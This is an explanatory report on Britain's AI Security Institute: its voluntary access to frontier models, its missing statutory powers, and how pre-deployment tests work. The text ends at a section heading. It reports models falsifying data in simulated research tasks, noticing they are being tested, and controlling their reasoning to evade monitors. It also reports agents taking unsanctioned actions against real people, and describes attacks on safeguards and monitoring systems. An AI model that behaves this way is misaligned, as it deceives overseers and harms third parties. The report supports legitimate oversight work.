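# The British AI Security Institute: state testing of AI models without statutory powers

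## How Britain came to test AI models itself

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a group of British government scientists who test the most capable artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities, often before their developers release them to customers. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, and it took its present name in February 2025. It has more than a hundred technical staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers let the institute examine their work voluntarily, and they are free to stop because no Act of Parliament obliges them to show it anything.

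What dangers has voluntary testing found, and which has it removed? How much does it depend on the goodwill of the developers and of the United States government, which has jurisdiction over most of them? Could another country do the same, or does the arrangement work only for the first country to adopt it?

### Frontier models and how the institute tests them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model handles text, computer code and images well. The model may also be good at breaking into computers, even though no one set out to teach it that. Nobody can list a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters, so the practical way to discover them is to give the model tasks and watch what it does.

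Pre-deployment testing takes place before customers get the model. According to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told a conference in Qatar in December 2026, "Released models cannot be recalled." That is strictly true only of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off later, though people will already have had access to it.

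The institute uses several methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading of its abilities, as Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, explained in *Our First Year*. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work in depth through a scenario with the model. Human uplift studies resemble randomised medical trials. People who stand in for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt parts of a harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure how much better they do. These methods can give different results. A model might answer examination questions about viruses very well and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench, and it takes an uplift study to show this. Testers also attack a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help,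 such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring.

Ilott and Leung insisted that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. Because results often contain sensitive material, the institute withholds some of them. The tests give the government evidence for deciding whether, when and how to intervene.

### A tester is not a regulator

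Unlike a regulator, the institute has no rules of its own to enforce and cannot fine anyone. Ofcom, for example, which regulates British broadcasting and telecoms, also enforces the Online Safety Act, which lets it demand information from companies and fine those that break the rules.

Ministers tend to blur the difference between having expertise and having legal powers. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by Kanishka Narayan as minister for AI, began with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which at first had four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. He concluded that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. That is fair, but the inspectors of 1833 had both, because the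 Factory Act that created their posts also gave them a right to enter the mills. The institute's scientists have the expertise but no equivalent right, so they depend on being invited to test models.

On the institute's first anniversary, in November 2024, Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's intention to put it on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later the promised bill had not become law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models and had just lost early access for 17 days at the request of the White House.

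### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government set up in the spring of 2023 with an initial £100m and that was called the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. Its job was to bring researchers who understood the new models into government, which had hardly any. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor Sunak appointed as chair, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that when he arrived in June 2023, the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had only one AI researcher, who advised the secretary of state.

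In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. A second, narrower agreement mattered more for testing. In it, 11 countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. At the summit Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute started with a staff, a budget and a public promise of cooperation from the companies, but it had no statutory basis.

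The government chose this approach for reasons set out in Hogarth's report of May 2024. AI was moving so fast that premature or very broad regulation could damage innovation, and policymakers first needed people who could measure the risks. Hogarth called the result "a startup inside the government", and it did move quickly. Within months of the summit the institute had tested a frontier model before its release. By its first anniversary it had evaluated 16 models, some already on the market and others unreleased. According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the count had passed 30 by the summer of 2026, and the institute had access agreements with the major developers.

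### A new name in 2025

Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, kept the institute but renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented this as a change of emphasis. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks to national security and on crime, including weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

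The institute's actual work probably did not change much, though this is less clear. Before the renaming, its tests already covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, models that act on their own, and safeguards. The only other subject they covered was AI's impact on society, which seemed the most likely to be dropped under the new name. Yet in October 2026 the institute's home page prominently featured its large experiments on how AI models persuade people, which the journal *Science* had published. The mission on the same page was close to the one Ilott and Leung had given in 2024, which was to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

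### Which department it answers to

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and within a week abolished DSIT, which Sunak had created three years earlier. The institute now answers to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), lists the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector among the responsibilities that were to move there.

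The official fact sheet places the institute in the Cabinet Office. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, instead placed it under "the new Number 10 unit", meaning the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which Burnham had just created to house Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet gives that office a new AI Taskforce. The official allocation should take precedence, though the difference matters little in practice because both offices work directly for the prime minister. The institute's own website is out of date. In October 2026 it still described the institute as a research organisation within DSIT, which Burnham had abolished. The same line was at the foot of the page on 30 November, when the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham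 from AI Security Institute*.

The institute had no statute. It was a directorate of DSIT, a government ministry, and had no legal existence of its own, so a prime minister could move or close it without asking Parliament.

It is too early to say whether the move has made the institute stronger. Ball recalled that the Government Digital Service, a unit founded in 2011 to put public services online, did well early on because it had the Cabinet Office's backing and could force reluctant departments to cooperate. The institute may gain similar influence within Whitehall, but it is not clear that it gains any over a company in San Francisco. Ball worried more that Burnham had spread AI policy across so many departments that no one would be in control of it. The government's AI incubator went to the culture department, and emerging technologies went to the business department. Narayan gained the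 right to attend Cabinet but not full membership, and Ball could not tell how much of this work the minister would oversee from day to day. The October speech on the factory inspectors was published under the names of both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the brief seems to span the two.

### Staff and pay

The technical team grew from that single researcher in June 2023 to more than 30 people by May 2024. DSIT's annual report of July 2026 put it at over a hundred, and Narayan gave the same round figure in October. The early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Oxford professors Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. All three became research directors. The institute also built its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. In May 2024 Hogarth reported that these agents had placed it among the top three teams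 on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. That month the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit where AI developers do.

Ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted such people, because salaries depend on grade and are far below what AI companies pay researchers. The institute's job advertisements in 2025 placed research posts outside the usual pay framework for the government's digital specialists and offered the normal base salary for the grade plus a "technical talent allowance". Total packages ranged from about £65,000 to £145,000, and the allowance made up roughly half of the highest ones.

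That salary is high for a civil servant but low for a frontier AI researcher. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged that the institute had brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, so something besides money must be attracting people. On its home page, the institute offers recruits substantial computing resources, a structure that lets it "operate like a startup", and priority access to top models. Developers provide that access, and if they withdrew it, the institute would lose both the models and part of its appeal to recruits.

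### Money

The government's June 2025 spending plans set aside £240m for the institute, out of £2bn for AI as a whole, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £2bn covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) reported, so the institute's share averages £60m a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for the institute, without specifying the period over which it would be provided.

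Metreweli, the intelligence chief, offered a different measure in Qatar that December, saying that the institute receives 0.004% of what the world spends on AI, as Constantin reported. AiSeek's *MI6 chief warns of AI-driven threats as Russian deaths pass 600,000* (2026), a summary on a news-aggregation site, gives the underlying figures as £80m a year for the institute and more than £2tn for the world. These figures produce the stated percentage, but no official budget line matches the £80m, so it is best taken as an approximation. The original settlement averages £60m a year, and the average would be £90m if the extra £120m were spread evenly over the same four years. The £80m falls plausibly between the two, perhaps reflecting a year in which only part of the new money has come through.

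The percentage is striking but not very informative, because worldwide spending on AI includes the chips and data centres that the industry runs on. A comparison with other British spending on AI may be more useful. The spending plans that gave the institute £240m also provided up to £500m for a Sovereign AI Unit to build up the country's own AI industry.

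## What the institute can ask for and what it cannot demand

The institute's budget pays for scientists and computing, but it doesn't give the institute the right to examine a company's model. Only Parliament can create that right. A statutory power allows a particular official or body to require something of someone else, with a penalty for refusal, and it comes from an Act of Parliament or regulations made under one.

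British ministers can hire scientists, publish research and sign memoranda without statutory powers, much as a private person could. Sunak set up the institute this way, but ministers can't compel anyone without legal authority. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765) an English court ruled against the king's messengers, who had broken into a writer's house and taken his papers on a minister's warrant, because no law authorised them to. By the same principle, an official can't take a model from an unwilling developer unless a law allows it.

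### Five powers a tester might have

Five kinds of power would matter to a body that tests AI models:

- obtaining a model, by ordering the developer to let testers use it, whether or not customers can;
- obtaining information, such as the developer's own test results or its records of an incident;
- requiring a fix, for instance a stronger safeguard against requests for help with a chemical weapon;
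- stopping a release, or withdrawing a model already on sale;
- punishing refusal with a fine or a prosecution, without which any of the other orders is only a request.

Parliament can grant some of these powers without the rest. Inspectors at the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand wreckage and records after a crash, and anyone who obstructs them commits an offence, but they can't ground an aircraft. They make recommendations to bodies such as the Civil Aviation Authority, which can ground one. Parliament could likewise let the institute demand models without turning it into a regulator.

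The institute has none of the five. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs, concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the official and company assessments of a model differ. On 30 November 2026, Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

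Ministers have defended the institute's lack of statutory powers as a policy. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would grant such powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan repeated this principle in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It makes sense for a tool that sorts job applications, since the employment and equality regulators know that field, but it doesn't help much with an unreleased model, which is not yet used outside the developer's own offices.

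In place of powers, the institute has a series of promises from developers. They vary a good deal in what they commit anyone to.

### The Bletchley statement, November 2023

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the agreement on testing from the Bletchley Park summit. It is a chair's statement, the British hosts' summary of what the participants agreed, and not a treaty or a contract. The participants were ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

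All of them "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The developers accepted a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", which means testing their own models. The wording on outside tests covers governments, which recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The statement does not commit any company to give a model to anyone.

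Even the governments' role has limits. It covers models "developed within their countries" and follows "locally applicable legal frameworks". Britain had no such framework for frontier models, and American companies develop most such models. Under a further sentence, countries where people use a model remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, which gives Britain a reason to test American models but no way to obtain them. The participants closed with a "shared ambition" to put all this into practice. They set no penalty, and the only deadline applies to the institute, which was to have its tests ready in time for the models due in 2024.

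People soon remembered the agreement as firmer than it was. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described four major developers as having agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, and cited a report that three of them had not done so by April 2024. The developers may have given ministers that assurance in person, but the published statement did not include it, so it is hard to say exactly what commitment a company would have broken by refusing.

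### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made promises of their own by accepting the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more had joined by February 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that reproduces and annotates the text, summarises the commitments as a promise to write responsible scaling policies, which are company rules on the precautions a model needs as it becomes more dangerous.

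Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no precaution could keep a model's risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That is the closest any of these texts comes to a power to stop a release, but the company holds it. The company chooses the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether the precautions are adequate. Governments contribute to the choice of threshold only "as appropriate".

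A footnote defining "home governments" matters more for the British institute. Companies agreed that their risk assessments should consider the results of evaluations, "as appropriate", by independent outside testers, by their home governments and by other bodies those governments think suitable. The footnote defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, that is the United States. Britain helped to broker the commitments, but it is not the home government of any of the original 16 companies, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. The institute can still qualify as an independent tester, or as a body the American government thinks suitable, but a commitment to consider a tester's results is weaker than a commitment to give the tester access.

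The promise of openness has exceptions too. Companies may withhold from the public whatever would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detail with "trusted actors", including home governments, but again only "as appropriate". The text does not specify what they should share or when. Belfield (2025) took up that question eight months later, weeks before the French summit, in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

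The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. They set no consequences for breaches and appointed nobody to check for them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* complains that hardly anyone checked what companies' existing safety plans required or whether the companies were following them. It also regrets that the commitments did not cover internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff before any release. That omission is serious for a tester because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without triggering pre-deployment testing.

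### The memoranda of 2025

In 2025 the government signed separate memoranda of understanding with three developers. These are mostly about economic growth and the use of AI in public services, and only a small part of each is about the institute.

Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025, the day before the institute changed its name. Only one clause of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns the institute. Under it, the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The clause doesn't mention access to models.

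The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) has a section on exchanging technical information, in which the parties agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. The wording on specific steps is looser, as the work "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute and setting up a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore".

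Of the three memoranda, only Google DeepMind's, from December 2025, promises access. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties didn't define "priority", and the clause doesn't specify whether access comes before release, how long it lasts or what testers may do with it. The memorandum runs for 36 months, to about the end of 2028. The legal party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, but Demis Hassabis, the head of the London laboratory, signed it.

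On the same day, the company announced another memorandum, this one directly with the institute and about research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that it would involve sharing "proprietary models, data and ideas" for joint work on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning. They added that the institute had been testing the company's most capable models since November 2023, two years before either memorandum. The company seems to have put an existing practice in writing, as Anthropic and OpenAI probably did, since their memoranda both refer to partnerships already under way.

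All three of the government's memoranda state that they are voluntary and not legally binding, and none sets out a consequence for breaching it. Google's adds that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts. That is a sensible guard against favouritism, but it also means the government can't openly offer business as a reward for access.

The institute's own access agreements with the major developers may well be more precise than the memoranda. A court can enforce a contract if the parties meant it to be binding, but only against a company that chose to sign it. A developer that disliked the terms could decline to renew the agreement.

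### Three of the four tools of government

*The Tools of Government* (1983), by the British political scientist Christopher Hood, offers a useful way to classify such a body. It sorts the means by which governments act on society into four kinds: information, authority, money and organisation. Information, which Hood called "nodality", is the advantage of sitting where many lines of communication meet. Authority is the official power to demand, forbid, permit or certify. Money can buy cooperation, and organisation is the staff and equipment with which a government does a job itself.

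The institute is strongest in organisation, because its scientists can run difficult tests themselves. It also has money, some of which it passes on to outside researchers. Its information is valuable because it has examined unreleased models that rival companies don't show one another. But it depends on the developers for this information, and they could stop supplying it.

The institute lacks authority, even in its mildest form. Hood counted certificates as a use of authority because an official seal changes how others treat whatever carries it. The institute issues no certificates, so a developer that stays away from its tests gives up no official approval.

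### Whether other British laws reach an unreleased model

Other public bodies do have powers over technology companies, and some of these stretch further than one might expect.

Data protection law probably comes closest. Developers train models on text that is often about identifiable people, which counts as processing personal data even if they never release the model. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the regulator can demand information, inspect a company's processing, order it to stop, and fine it up to £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So for models within the Act's territorial reach, a British official can already use several of the five powers before release. But the regulator can use them only to protect personal data, not to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A developer that trains its models abroad might also dispute that the Act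 applies.

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services with users in Britain, such as social networks and search engines, rather than to models. It has some effect before launch, because a company must assess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to a service, which could include adding a new model. Ministers have since taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots into the Online Safety Act's scope, as one of them told MPs (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Even with chatbots in scope, the Act would not cover a model on a developer's private servers, because that model is not a service.

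Criminal law can apply to the model itself. Narayan told the Commons that the government was creating an offence to cover AI models optimised for child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). Such an offence need not depend on the model being released. However, it concerns models built for a criminal purpose, which are a different problem from a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability that nobody intended.

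Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can examine, alter or block deals that give someone control of a sensitive company or asset. AI is among the sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain acquisitions. The sale of a model's parameters might count as such a deal, but a developer that trains a model and sells access to it in the ordinary way doesn't usually transfer control of a company or asset, so ministers usually can't use the Act to intervene.

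Cyber law, if anything, restricts the institute. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, so the institute's testers need the developer's permission to access a private model. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed on 30 November 2026, would bring data centres under security rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those rules could protect a model stored in Britain from theft, but the government wouldn't learn from them what the model can do.

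The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reached a similar view of the law as a whole, though its concerns were discrimination and privacy rather than weapons. The committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and complained that the law does not target those who create AI systems.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has all five kinds of power over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, with access to the model or its source code (Article 92). It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, including for refusing access (Article 101).

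The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU's institutions negotiated over in 2026, was mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. The Commission did not propose delaying its own powers over general-purpose models.

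Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which complicates the contrast with Britain. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The developer may learn this during training, but the Act gives the Commission no clear right to test the model before launch. The British institute has often examined models at that stage, with the developer's consent.

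## What access to an unreleased model consists of

The "access" that Google DeepMind promises in its memorandum can mean very different things. One developer might let testers question a nearly finished model for a few days, while another might give them a version without safeguards for a month, let them retrain it, and have its engineers explain how the model works.

Access varies in when it starts and how long it lasts, which version of the model the developer supplies, how deeply testers can examine the model, what the developer tells them about its training and safeguards, and what they may publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information and time, and includes the choice of version under model access. The choice of version deserves separate attention because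 testers can examine a model deeply and still learn little if it differs from the one customers will get.

### How two institutes tested two models in 2024

Some of the most detailed public accounts of pre-deployment testing date from late 2024. The institute (UK AISI in the joint reports) worked with its American counterpart at the time, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The procedure is still a good guide to what testers do, although newer models have long since surpassed both.

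The two governments had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, but each institute also had to reach agreements with the developers. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how staff write down their methods and scoring rules, and even draft the report, before they get the model, because there is little time once access begins. They give each company and exercise a code name, and only people on a named list can see the material.

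The developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't give testers the parameters. The testers' software sends the model text and receives its replies through a programming interface (API), much as a customer's software would. The institute wants developers to guarantee that they won't log this traffic. A developer that kept the test questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or not.

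US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that, once connected to Claude, staff ran a set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and the test environment before running the full set. In many of the tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command on a sealed-off virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent it all back, until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the hacking tasks the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in the target system, which allowed a program to score the result.

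To make the scores meaningful, both the British and the American testers compared the difficulty of their hacking tasks with human ability. The British had experts grade each task by the skill it required, and gave Claude ten attempts at each. Claude solved 90% of the tasks at the level of a technical person with no security training, but only 36% of those at the level of an apprentice with one to three years in the job. The Americans used 40 tasks from hacking competitions, where they knew how long the fastest human team had taken. The hardest task Claude solved had taken the fastest team 75 minutes, and the hardest in the set almost 25 hours.

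When Claude failed a task, the British testers sometimes gave it hints to find out how much human help it would need. In one task it found two of the three weaknesses in a system, but even with hints it couldn't carry out the central part of the attack. The amount of help needed matters because real attackers would work alongside a model rather than leave it running unattended.

The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before its model was released. They published the report on Claude only on 19 November, four weeks after customers got the model, and the report on o1 on 18 December.

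By the autumn of 2026, the institute could see more of how a model reasons, but it still had little time for testing. At least one developer was publishing the institute's findings on the day it released a model.

### When testing starts and how long it lasts

Both joint reports describe "a limited period of access" without giving a number of days. UK AISI had said it planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. Tests with some manual work, such as new attacks on the safeguards, would take one to two weeks. The most thorough tier, which can include human uplift studies, would take several weeks.

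Developers have often allowed less time. Charnock and colleagues noted that the institute had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The institute considers a week enough for automated tests and little else.

A developer can also give the institute no time to test a model before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's release in September 2026. Testers can still examine a model as customers once it is on sale, but its safeguards may then hide what it can do, and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests.

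Short tests are particularly likely to miss rare failures. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had three days with Astra. Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 of the runs.

If Apollo had managed only 100 runs, it would probably have seen no falsifications. If 0.17% is the true rate and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is 0.9983 to the power of 100, or about 84%. Apollo would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. As a rule of thumb, a set of runs without failures rules out only failure rates above three divided by the number of runs, so 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Even at a rate of 0.17%, a million such tasks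 would produce about 1,700 falsifications.

For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 runs were plenty because it falsified data in 36 of them. As models become better behaved, testers need more runs to catch the remaining misbehaviour. Apollo could do 10,000 in three days because OpenAI gave it a fast connection and the task could be automated. Long hacking exercises are slower and more expensive to repeat. The length of each attempt also matters. The institute found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable an agent appears, according to its list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*.

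The institute ran short of time in its own tests of Astra. It measured how well the model could control what it wrote in its reasoning, an ability that might help it hide something from a monitor. But it didn't complete the tests in which Astra would have worked as an agent under monitoring, so it made no claim about whether the model could escape detection in practice. OpenAI published the institute's explanation that "a limited amount of testing time" had restricted the depth of its analysis.

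Giving testers more time may require the developer to delay a release and assign staff to help. Testing earlier can also make the results less informative, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, and the earlier testers get it, the less it may resemble the finished product. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, but admitted that nobody had settled how similar a proxy must be.

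### Which version the developer supplies

OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers wrote workarounds, found that some faults remained, made further repairs and reran all the tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). o1 then solved 79% of the easiest British hacking tasks, against 90% for the best of the older models they compared it with. The testers couldn't tell whether o1 was worse at simple hacking or whether the early version's trouble with tools had lowered its score, and they made no claims about any other version.

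This version of o1 also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. The joint report on Claude had a section on safeguards, in which the British testers found that known attacks on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked unchanged on the new one. The o1 report had no such section, and the testers could not have assessed safeguards that OpenAI had not yet added.

Safeguards, however, make dangerous abilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may or may not know the answer. OpenAI had this problem when it tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI used as its warning level, but 90% when the company counted every refusal as a correct answer. The true figure is somewhere between the two scores, and testing a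 version that had never been trained to refuse would have narrowed the range.

That is why the institute asks for both the version customers will get and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse. It also wants to be able to switch the surrounding filters on and off. It is doubtful that it had any of this in its earliest tests. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the original model of June 2024, infers that the institute had only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. The inference is reasonable, though it rests only on what Anthropic didn't say. The post contrasts Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

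Developers still supply unfinished versions of their models. In November 2025 the institute published results from "a pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Such results can indicate possible problems in the final model but are less reliable as measurements of it.

### How far into the model testers can look

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model text and read its output, which sometimes includes its reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. White-box access lets them examine and alter everything, including the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

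Access to a model's reasoning has become more important as models have learned to recognise tests. Without it, testers who see good behaviour can't tell whether the model would behave equally well outside a test. The institute could read Astra's raw reasoning and saw that the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but couldn't establish how far this affected its behaviour. Apollo could read the reasoning on two of its three days. It had never had the same access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often each model noticed it was being tested.

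OpenAI's customers normally see summaries of a model's reasoning. The institute intended to use such summaries to monitor models during its own cyber tests, but it reported that up to 80% of them were missing in some long hacking simulations.

Testers can't determine what a skilled person could get a model to do by retraining it unless they can fine-tune it themselves. This limitation is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain, and for models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Testers also need access to the model's internals to rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

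Deeper access can also partly make up for limited testing time. A model chooses each word, or part of a word, by giving every candidate a probability. A tester who can read those probabilities can estimate how likely a bad answer is without waiting for the model to produce one. This would help most with short answers, and is harder to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of steps before anything goes wrong.

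Developers have reasons to be careful. Researchers have used these same probabilities to work out secret details of a model's design, and a leaked list of ways round the safeguards would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the danger by keeping the parameters on their own servers or bringing testers on site. They add that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside tests. That last argument is weak, because volunteering for shallow tests doesn't show that deep ones are worth the risk. Testers can also have accidents. In 2026 AI agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October the institute described how it had since tightened its test environment.

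On this scale, everything the institute requested in 2024 except fine-tuning counts as black-box access, including the helpful-only version. Its alignment and monitoring tests of Astra also seem to have been black-box, although OpenAI had classed the model as its first to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for models that represent a step change. The institute has also gained other kinds of access. By July 2026, it was attacking the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally and customers never see.

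### What the developer explains

Testers can answer some questions faster by asking the developer than by testing the model. For example, a model that does well on a set of problems may have worked out the answers or met them in training. The developer can check by searching its training data, but outsiders usually can't. In 2024 the British testers instead used a mix of public hacking tasks and ones they had written privately. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks, which might have meant that it had seen some of the public ones, but there were too few tasks to be sure. Two years later the institute still warned that one of its measurements of Astra might be too high because the model might have met the answers in training.

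The institute therefore wants regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, before and during a test, and access to their internal results. If an outside team gets a much lower score than the developer did, it has probably failed to bring out the model's full ability. Even an assurance that the outside team can't verify is better than no information. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings.

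Testers also need to know what the developer will add to the model when customers use it. A refusal might come from the model's training or from an instruction the developer puts at the start of every conversation, which the developer could quickly remove. But explanations can't replace the other kinds of access. Even the complete training data wouldn't make a backdoor easy to find from outside, and testers with four days have little time to read long documents.

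### What the tester may publish

Testers can still reach a conclusion when publication is restricted, but no one else can check it. The joint report on Claude includes the American findings on biology and only a note that the British ones would not appear "at this time", so readers can't tell whether the two teams agreed. The institute alone may have decided to leave its findings out, since it withholds sensitive results.

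Developers' own documents have changed more. In 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* each mentioned the joint tests in a single sentence. OpenAI's card for Astra, published on the day of release, has two sections on the institute's work, including unflattering results and what the institute had been unable to test. The institute published its own account 25 days later, on 28 September. Customers could therefore read the main findings as soon as they got the model, four weeks sooner than with Claude in 2024, but in a document that OpenAI had edited.

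## What the tests have found about AI models

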